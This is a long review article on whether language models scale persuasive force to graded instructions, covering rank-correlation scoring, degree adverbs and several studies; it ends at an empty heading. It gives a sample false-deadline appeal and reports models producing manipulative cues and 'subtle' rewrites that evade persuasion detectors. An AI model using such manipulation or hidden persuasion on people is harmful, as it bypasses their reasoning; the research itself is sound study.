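# Whether language models adjust persuasive force when told how strongly to argue

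## What graded persuasion is and what following it correctly would mean

Graded persuasion is persuasion at a strength chosen beforehand. A person who asks a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a request) to defend an opinion can also say how hard it should argue, for example "gently", "fairly firmly", "as strongly as possible", or "3 on a scale from 0 to 4". Researchers have begun to measure whether models follow these graded instructions, and the answer depends a good deal on how they define "arguing harder" and what they count as obeying.

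The following case is an invented illustration. A resident asks a model to argue that the council should ban private cars from the town centre, and wants the argument at three strengths:

- Mild: "The council could consider closing the town centre to private cars. The streets might be pleasanter, though people who drive in would have to change their habits."
- Moderate: "The council should close the town centre to private cars. Cleaner air and safer crossings are worth a longer walk from the car park."
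- Maximal: "Close the town centre to cars. Children walk to school through exhaust fumes, and a ten-minute stroll from a car park is no reason to let that go on. Write to your councillor, and get your neighbours to write too."

Suppose that every factual statement in these versions is true. The model could also have written the maximal version like this:

- Maximal, with false urgency: "Close the town centre to cars. The council votes tonight and will never reopen the question. Write within the hour or lose your only chance."

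Both maximal versions are forceful, but one argues from exhaust fumes and the other from a false deadline, since the council in this example has set no date for a vote. A reader can go and look at the street, weigh the walk against the fumes, and disagree. The deadline is meant to leave no time for weighing anything. Manipulation can also be mild. "A car-free centre might be worth a thought; the shops in the next town seem to have done rather well out of theirs" is very mild advocacy, but it is a lie if the writer knows that those shops lost trade.

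### What makes a text forceful

Rhetorical intensity is how forcefully a text argues, as readers perceive it. It has four components. Pressure is the push on the reader to agree or act, such as the illustration's call to write to a councillor and recruit the neighbours. Emotional appeal is the use of feelings, such as worry about children. Certainty is how firmly the text states its claims, which rises in the illustration from "could consider" through "should" to a command. One-sidedness is how much the text omits or dismisses the opposing case. The mild version grants that drivers will have to change their habits, while the maximal one mentions their walk only to dismiss it.

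The four components rise together in the car-ban texts, but they don't have to. A surveyor's report that a bridge will fail within the year is certain but unemotional, while a charity letter can be very emotional and still hedge every claim. An instruction to "argue more strongly" therefore doesn't specify which component the model should raise. "Be more persuasive" is even vaguer, since it could mean writing more forcefully or getting a better result. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, tested whether models can set a stylistic quality to a chosen level, and they used separate scales for persuasiveness and assertiveness.

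Defining intensity by what readers perceive carries a risk. *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, an article on method in persuasion research, warns against defining a kind of message by its effect on the audience's state of mind, as when researchers define a fear appeal by the fear it arouses. If "forceful" meant "moves readers", forceful texts would change more minds by definition, and no experiment could find otherwise. Perceived force avoids the worst of this problem because a reader can find a text overbearing and remain unmoved, but people still differ in what they hear as forceful. The four components therefore remain useful, because a researcher can point to a command or a missing counterargument in the text.

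### Where manipulation comes in

The definitions of influence relevant here come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), also by a DeepMind team, restates them for experimental use as follows.

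Rational persuasion works through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation influences a decision by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, whether by exploiting a cognitive bias or by misrepresenting information. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is not persuasion, because it forcibly restricts a person's choices, as in the threat "Sign the petition or we publish your home address."

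The false deadline in the illustration is both manipulative and deceptive, but manipulation does not require deception. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that someone can exploit another person's emotions without planting any false belief. They also hold that sound deliberation includes relevant emotional information, so they do not treat emotion as suspect in itself. For example, worry about real exhaust fumes is a legitimate part of an argument about traffic.

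Applying these definitions to actual sentences is harder. For their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues picked out eight manipulative cues, which are identifiable pieces of text that use a manipulative tactic. They include appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, social conformity pressure and false urgency. An appeal to fear, as they define it, requires the writer to exaggerate a real danger or invent one, so the exhaust fumes would not count. They define false urgency as pressuring someone "by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity", but that wording doesn't require the timeframe to be false. Read literally, it could include an honest reminder that the council votes tonight. The cues therefore overlap with pressure and emotional appeal, two ingredients of plain forcefulness, and a strict rater will tend to find more manipulation in any text that pushes harder. Anyone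 who reports that force and manipulation rise together has to address this objection.

Some theorists would not see an objection here. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) reviews accounts that place persuasion, manipulation and coercion on a single scale, from little or no pressure to the most, with the receiver's freedom to choose shrinking as the pressure increases. If that is right, a request for more pressure is already a request to move towards manipulation. In the paper's example, a friend gets you to the pub by implying that you would be a bad friend if you stayed at home, which could plausibly count as persuasion, manipulation or coercion.

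The calm lie about the shops is hard to place on the single line because it applies hardly any pressure. Theorists also commonly say that manipulation is covert. Muir and colleagues predicted that people would see manipulative and coercive techniques as more hidden than persuasive ones. But their 164 British participants, asked about techniques from a list of 42, saw the manipulative and coercive techniques as overt and harmful, and the persuasive ones as covert and low in harm. Participants rated descriptions of techniques, not live conversations, but their ratings suggest that ordinary readers notice manipulation that theorists expect them to miss.

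Keeping force and manipulation apart is more useful for studying graded instructions, because researchers can then test how the two are related. However, El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", and they give the example of a fitness coach who cites scientific evidence for exercise and also shames the client's body. Because whole messages often mix the two, it is more practical to look for individual cues and report a cue rate, the share of a model's responses that contain at least one cue.

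### What counts as following the instruction

Calibration is agreement between the degree the user requested and the degree the model delivered. It has four parts: order, spacing, range and consistency.

Order is the easiest requirement to state. Labroo and colleagues use five levels, from 0 for no presence of a quality to 4 for its maximal presence. They define a perfect model as one whose five texts, ranked by how much of the quality they show, fall exactly in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Suppose readers rate the forcefulness of five such texts from 0 to 10 and give them hypothetical scores of 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 9.0. The order is perfect, but a user who raised the setting one level at a time would notice no change for the first three steps and then a large jump at the fourth.

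That is a failure of spacing, which means that equal steps in the request should produce roughly equal steps in the text. Range is the distance between a model's floor and its ceiling, the lowest and highest intensity it produces whatever the user requests. The floor in this example is 5, although level 0 means no persuasive force. Consistency means that the same instruction yields about the same degree of persuasion each time, whether the topic is car bans or school uniforms and whenever the request is made.

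At the top of the range, how strong "as strongly as possible" is depends on the model's ability, so a user cannot easily complain that the result fell short. The instruction also doesn't specify whether the model may use false deadlines.

Researchers usually score order with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), which compares two rankings of the same items:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

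Here *n* is the number of texts, and *d* is the difference between a text's intended and actual rank. Identical rankings give ρ = 1, and exactly reversed rankings give ρ = −1. Suppose a model orders five levels correctly except that it swaps levels 2 and 3. Two texts are each one place off, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. With only three levels (mild, moderate and maximal), swapping two neighbours gives ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(3 × 8) = 0.5.

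Swapping two adjacent texts therefore lowers ρ by 0.1 on a five-point scale and by 0.5 on a three-point scale, so scores from scales of different length are not directly comparable. Because the formula squares rank differences, large errors lower ρ disproportionately. If the five-level model swaps its mildest and strongest texts and gets the middle three right, ρ drops to −0.6. The short formula assumes no ties. When texts do tie, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and the researcher computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

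### How English marks degree

A number from 0 to 4 at least makes the requested degree of persuasion explicit. Most people will use words instead, and then someone has to decide how far apart "mildly" and "strongly" should be.

Linguists commonly cite the classification in a 1985 grammar of English by Randolph Quirk and colleagues. It divides degree words into amplifiers, which scale upwards, and downtoners, which scale downwards. hellog (2020), a blog on the history of English, reproduces many of the grammar's examples. The amplifiers are maximizers, such as "absolutely", "completely" and "utterly", and boosters, such as "greatly", "highly" and "strongly". The downtoners include approximators ("almost", "nearly"), compromisers ("rather", "sort of") and diminishers ("mildly", "slightly", "somewhat"). "Quite" appears among the maximizers, the compromisers and the diminishers, so an instruction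 to argue "quite strongly" could reasonably mean several things.

Some degree words also imply an end point. *Exploring Fine-Tuned Embeddings that Model Intensifiers for Emotion Analysis* (2019) gives "totally" and "completely" as examples, and "very" as a word that implies no such boundary. "As strongly as possible" is like "completely" in implying an end point, while "very strongly" always leaves room for a stronger argument.

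In *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components* (1955), the psychologist Norman Cliff looked for a "law of word mixture" that would predict the strength of an adverb-adjective phrase from the strengths of its parts. His better-known 1959 study supplied one. As Tabach (2026) summarises it in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Cliff surveyed people's judgements and showed that adverbs such as "slightly" and "extremely" can behave as stable multipliers of an adjective's perceived intensity. If an adjective lies at distance *s* from neutral and the adverb has the value *c*, the phrase lies at *c* × *s*. With invented values of −2 for "bad", 0.5 for "slightly" and 1.5 for "extremely", "slightly bad" comes to −1 and "extremely bad" to −3. The same adverb moves a strong adjective further than a weak one, and it moves good and bad words in opposite directions because it shifts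 both towards neutral or both away from it.

Linguists still discuss this as Cliff's law, but the multipliers may be less reliable than the name suggests. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports that degree adverbs changed a phrase's sentiment only a little on average, and often inconsistently. "Certainly" raised the positive score of "important" by about 0.21 points but lowered that of "hope" by about 0.31. Among the adverbs studied, only "less" had a large effect, cutting the intensity of positive words by 0.835 points and working much like "not".

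Nouwen's *Vacuity and competition in models of intensification* contrasts two explanations of an intensifier's strength. In one, each adverb's meaning is a multiplier. In the other, intensifiers mean nothing by themselves, and listeners infer a higher degree because the speaker made the effort to add a word. Bennett and Goodman's *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones* (2015) tested the second explanation by asking 30 Americans to guess the prices of laptops, watches and coffee makers described as "very expensive", "phenomenally expensive" and so on, using 40 intensifiers. Longer and rarer adverbs led to higher guesses, with each extra syllable adding about 9%. The effect was statistically reliable, but length and rarity together explained only about 1.5% of the variation.

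None of these studies had people judge whole arguments, and a multiplier for "bad" may not apply to a 300-word argument about traffic. A more modest lesson does seem to apply, which is that people tend to agree on the order of vague expressions even where they differ over the numbers, as Tabach notes in reviewing this research. It is therefore fair to expect a model to argue less forcefully when told to argue "mildly" than when told to argue "strongly". To judge whether the difference is the right size, someone would first have to find out how large a difference human readers expect.

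### Why people want the control, and where opinions divide

People have practical reasons to want control over how strongly a model argues. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, surveys experiments in marketing, e-commerce, public health, politics and charitable giving, including vaccination appeals and messages for people giving up smoking. Writing tools already offer a "persuasive tone" setting. A shop may want its sales assistant to recommend a product without badgering anyone, and a charity that pushes too hard may lose a donor. In health campaigns, the right strength can depend on the audience. In a study of messages urging parents to protect themselves and their children, Buller found that the influence of a message's features varied with how close people already were to acting. A student preparing for a debate, by contrast, wants the other side's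 case at full strength. A bounded-persuasion deployment is a product in which a company lets a model argue for something only up to a stated strength and by permitted means. Legal or in-house rules against manipulation may give the company further reason to want the limit to hold.

There are three competing views on whether models can supply this control. The first is that models follow graded instructions, so their text becomes more forceful in step with the request. This view draws on Labroo and colleagues, who measured generally strong control when they asked for one quality at a time. The second is that models follow such instructions only coarsely, telling weak requests from strong ones but merging many of the degrees between, much as the model Tabach tested turned ten intensity words into five typical numerical settings. The third is that a request for more persuasion also brings manipulation.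 Akbulut and colleagues provide some support for this, having found manipulative cues in 8.8% of responses from a model with a hidden persuasive goal and no instruction to use such cues, and in 30.3% when the instructions called for them. These views can be partly true together, since a model could treat "mildly" and "moderately" as the same request and still invent a deadline when asked to be as persuasive as possible.

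## The view that models follow graded instructions

This view requires, at a minimum, that a model can change a text's persuasive force in the direction the user asks for. The case is stronger if the model can also keep the force unchanged on request, and stronger still if it can produce several degrees of force in the right order. Researchers have tested all three abilities since 2024, and models have mostly done well, at least when the instruction mentions only persuasion.

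### More persuasive or less persuasive

*Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (Pauli, Augenstein and Assent, 2024) was an early test of whether models make text more or less persuasive when told to. GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral 8x7B rewrote short English texts that already tried to influence someone: news excerpts with propaganda techniques, clickbait, arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, chats about donating to charity, and US presidential debates. Half of the instructions asked for more persuasive language and half for less, all at a similar length. Three people read each of the 2,697 pairs, picked the text with more persuasive language, and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. They had no "equal" option because the researchers wanted a hunch even when the two texts were hard to tell apart.

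The annotators agreed reasonably well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority choice also matched the instruction closely when the model had to reduce persuasion. It matched less well when the model had to increase persuasion, and for the ChangeMyView arguments it showed no agreement with the instruction. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the forum's jargon was hard for both models and annotators. It may also matter that they chose source texts for being persuasive, which left less room to add persuasion than to remove it.

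To test more models without hiring more annotators, the researchers trained a small language model to predict the average human score for a pair, on a scale from −3 to 3. On pairs outside its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the human scores. A predictor that used only the difference in length reached 0.388. Length was worth checking because the models tended to write more when told to be more persuasive and less when told to be less persuasive, with LLaMA3 straying furthest from the original length. Length therefore accounts for some of what people judged persuasive, but far from all of it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that length limits can themselves make a text less persuasive, so researchers can't solve the problem simply by capping length.

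Pauli and colleagues gave five models a plain request to make each of 200 new texts sound more or less persuasive, then used the scorer to measure the changes. All five models changed the texts in the requested direction. Only the smallest, Mistral 7B, differed reliably from the rest at making texts more persuasive, while LLaMA3 was the best at making them less persuasive. The scorer tends to underestimate very large differences, so it is a poor measure of the largest changes a model can make.

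When asked to paraphrase a text, with no mention of persuasion, all five models reduced the persuasive language. Human annotators rated the originals as more persuasive than LLaMA3's plain paraphrases, by an average of 1.13 on the scale from −3 to 3. Someone who asks a model simply to rewrite a campaign leaflet will probably get a less persuasive version.

The model's assigned role also affected how persuasively it wrote. When the system prompt (the standing instructions for a whole conversation) cast LLaMA3 as a journalist for a tabloid magazine, it wrote much more persuasively than when cast as a journalist for a scientific one. In the tabloid role, even its plain paraphrases tended to be more persuasive than the originals. Among right-wing politician roles, more extreme ones led to more persuasive language. These results only partly support the view. The model clearly responds to its instructions,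 but the same request for strength produces different results depending on the role.

### Subtle, unchanged and intensified

Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, added an instruction to hold the force steady. Their benchmark, Persuaficial, starts from persuasive texts by people: 500 each from English news articles, diplomats' posts on X and ChangeMyView, plus news texts in German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. Four models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) turned these into about 65,000 new texts under four instructions:

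- Paraphrase: preserve the meaning and the level of persuasion strictly.
- Subtle: keep the content, but make its persuasiveness "more subtle and harder to detect".
- Intensified: keep the content, but refine the persuasion "for a stronger persuasive effect".
- Open-ended: write a short text from a one-sentence factual summary, and include persuasion.

Two trained annotators checked 400 of the English results. In 88.2% of cases, both agreed that the text kept the facts, was persuasive, and followed its instruction. Most of the failures were small factual errors, and on the persuasion criteria alone the figure rose to 97.69%. This is useful human evidence that models roughly follow the instruction, but the annotators answered yes or no on each criterion and did not rate how strong the persuasion was.

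The researchers also measured 196 linguistic features and compared each generated text with its human source. Intensified rewrites contained more comparative and superlative adverbs, such as "more" and "best". Subtle rewrites contained more uses of "might" and a larger share of plain declarative sentences. Of the four components of rhetorical intensity, these changes mainly affect certainty. Open-ended texts relied on imperatives, which are closer to pressure. Length can't explain much of the contrast between the two rewrites, since the intensified ones averaged 87 words and the subtle ones 81. However, many of the largest differences had little to do with strength. The models' texts generally had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than the human ones, and the comparison doesn't separate these traits from persuasion.

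The same four models then acted as detectors, classifying texts as persuasive or not. Modzelewski and colleagues scored them with F1, a measure of accuracy that falls when a detector misses persuasive texts or raises false alarms. Relative to the human originals in English, the average score fell by 0.67% for paraphrases and by 20.42% for subtle rewrites. It rose by 5.33% for intensified rewrites and by 9.75% for open-ended texts. The size of these changes varied a lot between detectors. On news texts, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 0.74 on the human originals, 0.40 on the subtle rewrites and 0.81 on the intensified ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.76, 0.65 and 0.80. In all 32 combinations of detector and text collection, however, subtle rewrites were the hardest to detect, paraphrases came next, and intensified rewrites were easier than both.

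Pauli and colleagues had earlier found that models softened a text when the instruction didn't mention persuasion. In Persuaficial, where the instruction was to keep the same level of persuasion, paraphrases softened very little. The two studies used different models and measures, and a yes-or-no detector would miss a small loss of force. Still, the comparison suggests that models can follow an instruction to keep a text as persuasive as it was.

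### Whether subtle text is weaker or harder to notice

A detector may label a text "not persuasive" because the argument is weaker or because its persuasive purpose is better hidden. Persuaficial can't separate these explanations because the models were instructed to do both. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would produce text that detectors miss, whatever its effect on readers.

The hedging in the subtle rewrites suggests that they are weaker. A text that says a policy "might" help claims less than one that says it will, and most people would call it milder. But the annotators accepted nearly all the texts they checked as persuasive, which would be odd if the subtle instruction had simply removed the persuasion. The annotators were trained specialists told to look for persuasion, so they could well have noticed what an ordinary reader would miss.

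Part of the puzzle comes from how rhetorical intensity is defined. If it means force as readers perceive it, then text whose persuasion readers fail to notice has low intensity, assuming that people and detectors miss the same things. This doesn't settle how much the text influences opinion. Mild-sounding text could move readers less because it claims less, or more because they are less wary of it. Testing this would require removing "harder to detect" from the instruction, having people rate the force of the results, and measuring opinions before and after reading.

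Persuaficial therefore supports the view only in part. It shows that models reliably distinguish an instruction to be subtle from an instruction to intensify, but not that the two are low and high settings on the same scale. A charity that wants gentle appeals for money should probably ask for "gentle" ones, because asking for "subtle" ones may produce covert appeals.

### Five levels on request

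Labroo and colleagues set a harder task. For arguments, they took 75 claims from an existing persuasion dataset, such as the claim that social media should not have to verify users' identities. Their template gave the model a claim and asked for a brief argument in its favour, with a named quality at a stated level such as "1/4". It described only the two ends of the scale. Each level was a separate request, so the model could not compare its texts and had to interpret the numbers fairly consistently to place its level 3 text above its level 2 text. The researchers repeated the exercise with 75 story openings and with 75 sets of structured data that the model had to turn into prose.

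The three main models were Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B, all open models that anyone can download and run. The B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-4.1, a stronger model from OpenAI, served as an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares another model's texts. It compared texts in pairs and picked the one with more of the quality being measured. An earlier attempt to have judges rank all the texts at once failed because they too often gave the lowest rank to the text they saw first.

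Even with two texts, a judge may favour whichever it reads first, so each pair went to GPT-4.1 in both orders. Each verdict gives a text 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If text *i* earns *F* against text *j* when the judge reads *i* first, and *L* when it reads *i* last, the score for the pair is the average of the two:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{F + L}{2}$$

If the judge always picks the text it sees first, *F* is 1 and *L* is 0, so the score is 0.5 and the pair counts as a tie. The five texts for each claim make ten pairs, and so twenty judgements. The researchers ranked each text by its total score against the other four, correlated those ranks with the requested levels for each claim, and averaged the correlations over the 75 claims.

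The table shows the average rank correlations for arguments. In the "fixed" rows, all five texts have the same level of the second quality, and each correlation is averaged over the five possible levels. In the "random" rows, the level of the second quality is chosen at random for each text.

| Quality under test | Llama 11B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness alone | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
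| Persuasiveness, humour fixed | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Persuasiveness, humour random | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Assertiveness alone | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Assertiveness, formality fixed | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Assertiveness, formality random | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The paper labels the two qualities in each pair only with letters, but its significance tests confirm that these rows are for persuasiveness and assertiveness, not humour and formality.

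The single-quality results are the best evidence for this view. On a five-level scale, swapping two neighbouring texts lowers the score by 0.1, so an average of 0.98 equals about one such swap for every five claims. Llama's 0.81 equals roughly two swaps per claim, which is much worse but still far from random. Persuasiveness scores were similar in the other tasks, at 0.80 to 0.97 for stories and 0.89 to 0.99 for structured data. The assertiveness scores also support this view, because "assertive" is a less ambiguous request than "persuasive" and the two stronger models ordered texts almost perfectly on both.

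The method can also give low scores, so the models' high scores for persuasiveness are not built into it. When the researchers asked for different levels of clarity in arguments, the same three models scored −0.02, 0.52 and 0.65. Llama, which had the lowest score, had no control over clarity.

Control also improves with size, at least among small models. In the same test of persuasiveness alone, Llama scored 0.68 at 3B parameters and 0.81 at 11B, while Gemma scored 0.88 at 4B and 0.98 at 12B. Phi, with 3.8B parameters, scored only 0.36. Supporters of this view can reasonably expect much larger models to do at least as well, but Gemma's 0.98 leaves almost no room for improvement on this measure.

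The published examples are less impressive than the numbers. For a claim about online privacy, all five of Llama's persuasiveness texts open with the same sentence, which describes action by governments and companies as "imperative". The level 0 text, which should contain no persuasion, also includes a warning about an "alarming rate of data breaches". The level 4 text adds that data misuse has damaged democracy and ends with a call to action. It is more forceful, but it is also nearly twice as long as the level 1 text. The template specified a brief argument without setting a length.

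Level 0 is difficult partly because arguing for a claim without being at all persuasive is close to a contradiction. Models may also use persuasive techniques by habit. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) audits the techniques they use in everyday conversations when nobody has asked them to persuade. Whatever the cause, the rank correlation can be high even if the level 0 arguments are still quite persuasive, and the reliability of an LLM judge's ranking depends on the quality of the judge.

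### When the instruction also asks for humour

The table's other rows show that control can weaken when a second attribute varies. With humour at a random level, the persuasiveness correlation for arguments dropped by 0.29 for Llama, 0.22 for Gemma and 0.15 for Qwen, all statistically significant. A model that swapped two texts two levels apart and ordered the rest correctly would score slightly higher than Llama's 0.52.

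Differences in humour could explain some of the drop in correlations in the random condition, even if models do follow graded instructions. If a level 3 argument is full of jokes and a level 2 argument has none, a judge may sensibly find the sober one more persuasive, even though the model was adjusting the text to both numbers. But this can't explain the fixed condition, where the correlations fell nearly as far although all five texts aim at the same level of humour.

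The scores at each humour level suggest that the models fail for different reasons. With humour set at 0, Gemma scored 0.96 for persuasiveness, barely below its score when the instruction didn't mention humour. Its score fell to 0.77 with humour at 2 or at 4. So Gemma seems to cope with a longer instruction but struggles to adjust its persuasiveness while being funny. Llama's score fell to 0.52 even with humour at 0, so the extra line in the instruction apparently caused most of its drop.

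Interference also depends on which qualities are combined. Adding a random level of formality left Qwen's control of assertiveness at 0.93, and a user would struggle to notice the loss. Humour may combine poorly with persuasion because a joke can undercut an argument in a way that formal wording doesn't.

These results matter in practice because few people ask for persuasive strength alone. A shop will want its assistant to be friendly, brief and on-brand as well as moderately persuasive. The single-quality scores measure an easier task, and the strongest form of the view holds only for that task.

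### What the case still lacks

The most obvious gap is that Labroo and colleagues tested no models above 14 billion parameters. They say larger models may behave differently. A search of work published up to December 2026 found no repeat of their test on that year's frontier models, the most capable ones available. Studies of more capable models have tested other things. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measured how far models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 moved people's political opinions. It compared two prompt conditions and did not vary the strength of the argument by degrees.

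The closest recent test found evidence against this view, though it didn't concern persuasion. *DIAL* (2026), by researchers at the National University of Singapore, MIT and other institutions, asked Gemma 2 9B to express concepts such as "Shakespeare" and stated in the prompt how strongly to follow the request, from 0 (ignore it) to 2 (follow it strongly). Stating the level did not give fine-grained control. Several differences from the study by Labroo and colleagues could explain the conflicting results. Gemma 2 9B is older and smaller than the Gemma model Labroo and colleagues used, and "follow this instruction at 1.5" is a stranger request than "persuasiveness 3/4". The judges also scored each response separately from 0 to 2, which may miss small differences that a side-by-side comparison would catch.

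What did work in *DIAL* was a method that bypasses the written number. A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next words. The researchers combined the probabilities that the model assigns with and without the instruction:

$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha} \times p_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

Setting *α* to 1 gives the model's normal response to the instruction, lower values weaken the instruction's influence, and higher values exaggerate it. The researchers then trained a small add-on to imitate these mixtures with less computation. As *α* increased from 0.5 to 2, the average score for expressing the concept rose smoothly from 0.20 to 1.42 out of 2. A model can evidently produce intermediate degrees that it does not produce when its prompt specifies the degree as a number.

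Human readers can also perceive such degrees, at least for emotion. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal state by increasing amounts and had people rate the emotional intensity of its text. Ratings rose for every emotion tested except surprise, five of the six. The average rose from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear and from 1.35 to 3.54 for sadness. This supports the idea that text can carry graded emotional appeal, but the researchers didn't instruct the model in writing to be more or less emotional.

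The other large gap is that these correlations measure only order, not the other parts of calibration. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller test in *Persona Dosing*, again with internal steering instead of instructions. They set target average scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 for seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Using one set of questions, they measured how steering strength affected each trait, then chose a strength for each target and checked it on new questions. For sycophancy in Qwen3 8B, the resulting averages were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5.

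That result covers spacing as well as order, and the study also reports range. Jin and colleagues found average errors of 4.7 to 6.2 points, counting only the targets a model could reach. Depending on the model, those were 14 to 22 of the 28 combinations of trait and target. None of the traits was persuasiveness. An equivalent test for graded instructions would ask a frontier model for arguments at several stated strengths, have people score each one, and report how far the scores were from the strengths requested, including those the model could not reach.

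## The view that models follow graded instructions only coarsely

Supporters of this view agree that a model argues harder when asked, but they doubt that it responds differently to "slightly harder" and "somewhat harder". They think a model has a few broad settings, perhaps "a little", "a lot" and "as much as possible", and that requests within one setting produce much the same text. The high correlations that Labroo and colleagues found don't rule this out, because the researchers asked for numbered levels from 0 to 4, whereas most people ask in words.

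Tabach ran the most direct test of degree words, although the model in that test was dividing up working time and not writing arguments.

### Ten adverbs, five amounts

Tabach put Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in charge of an imaginary work schedule. A job had three tasks whose shares of time had to add up to 100%, and the model changed the shares by sending numbers to a software tool. Each request said that architects should spend more time on innovation, with an adverb before "more". Only the adverb changed between requests.

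The ten adverbs, from weakest to strongest, were "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat", "mildly", "moderately", "considerably", "substantially", "significantly", "drastically" and "dramatically". Tabach ordered them with the help of Quirk's grammar but has not yet checked the order with human readers. Each request ran 30 times in a fresh session. The full experiment had 6,620 runs, half at temperature 0, which minimizes randomness in the model's choices, and half at 0.7, which allows more.

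At temperature 0, the ten adverbs produced only five different median shares. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50% in every one of their 30 runs. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly". The stronger words gave 60%, 65% or 70%, with "drastically" and "dramatically" both at 70%. The rank correlation between the intended order and the results was 0.845, so the results broadly followed the intended order. At temperature 0.7 the answers varied more, but there were still only six different medians, the correlation was 0.834, and the finer distinctions between adverbs were still missing.

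Tabach suggests that 50% is a hedge, the value that commits the model to least, and that the model may read "moderately" as an instruction to keep things moderate. Both ideas are guesses. The experiment had no request without an adverb, so 50% could be the model's answer to any request for more innovation, in which case the four weak adverbs had no effect. The experiment does rule out trouble using the tool, because the model set the exact share when a request named one. The fine distinctions were lost when the model turned a word into an amount.

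### The same word from a different starting point

In 6,000 of the runs, the request also gave the current share of time spent on innovation, at one of ten values from 0% to 89%. This starting share mattered much more than the adverb. At temperature 0, the starting share accounted for 0.782 of the variation in ranks and the adverb for 0.079. These figures come from separate tests, so they are not parts of one total.

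That comparison probably makes the words look weaker than they were, because Tabach measured the final share rather than the size of the change. Even if "slightly" always added five points, a request that started at 75% would end far above one that started at 10%, and the starting share would account for most of the variation. The word also mattered more when the share had more room to rise. For starting shares of 25% or less, the word accounted for 65.3% of the variation and the starting share for 12.5%. For starting shares between 32% and 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting share for 88.0%.

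The changes themselves are harder to explain away. When the starting share was 0% or 5%, the stronger words led to final shares about 40 points higher than the weaker words did. When it was 50%, the gap was 5 points. When it was 75%, all ten words led to a median of 80%, although the share could have risen by up to 25 points. At that level, asking for a drastic increase produced the same five-point rise as asking for a slight one.

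At 89%, the model left the schedule unchanged in 121 of 300 runs and replied in words instead, usually pointing out that the shares must add up to 100%. The five weakest words always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to a change. "Dramatically" led to a change in one of 30 runs, and "drastically" in 28, with a median of 91.2%. According to Tabach, "drastically" works like "as much as possible", which the model can satisfy however little room is left.

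### From working time to arguments

This experiment measured numbers, and there are good reasons to expect different results for prose. A model's answers may cluster at fifty per cent because it is a popular round number, and an argument has no equivalent. A share of time is also a single choice, while a 300-word argument contains hundreds, so a small difference in the request could show up in a few softer verbs. The evidence also comes from one small model doing one task, and it covers only requests for more.

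There is also no human comparison. If people treat "slightly" and "somewhat" as the same request, a model that does the same is interpreting the words correctly.

Some of the difficulty should still carry over to advocacy. The model has to decide how much "somewhat" means whether it is producing a percentage or a paragraph. In the schedule, Claude Haiku could set a share exactly when given the number, but no model can look up what an argument of 63% forcefulness sounds like. If anything, advocacy should be the less precise of the two tasks.

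The nearest evidence from prose concerns emotion. In *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, Kim and Khalid (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply with a requested valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how stirred up it is), each on a scale from −1 to 1. They raised the request step by step and had a separate model score the feeling in each reply. The correlation between requested and scored valence was 0.94, so the replies reliably moved in the right direction, but they moved much less than requested. The slope, meaning the change in the score for each one-point change in the request, was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal, whereas following the request exactly would give a slope of 1. Raising the requested valence from −1 to 1 therefore raised the scored valence by about half a point instead of two.

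No human readers took part. The scoring model was trained on mostly neutral text, so it may give too few extreme scores, but the same shortfall appeared with a second scoring model.

Llama was coarse in a different way from Claude Haiku. Haiku gave identical answers to neighbouring requests, whereas Llama's replies kept roughly the right order but stayed close together. A reader may not notice the difference, since two arguments a fraction of a point apart will sound alike. The arousal result is also the more worrying one for persuasion, because a stirring appeal depends on arousal.

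### What the view predicts for persuasion

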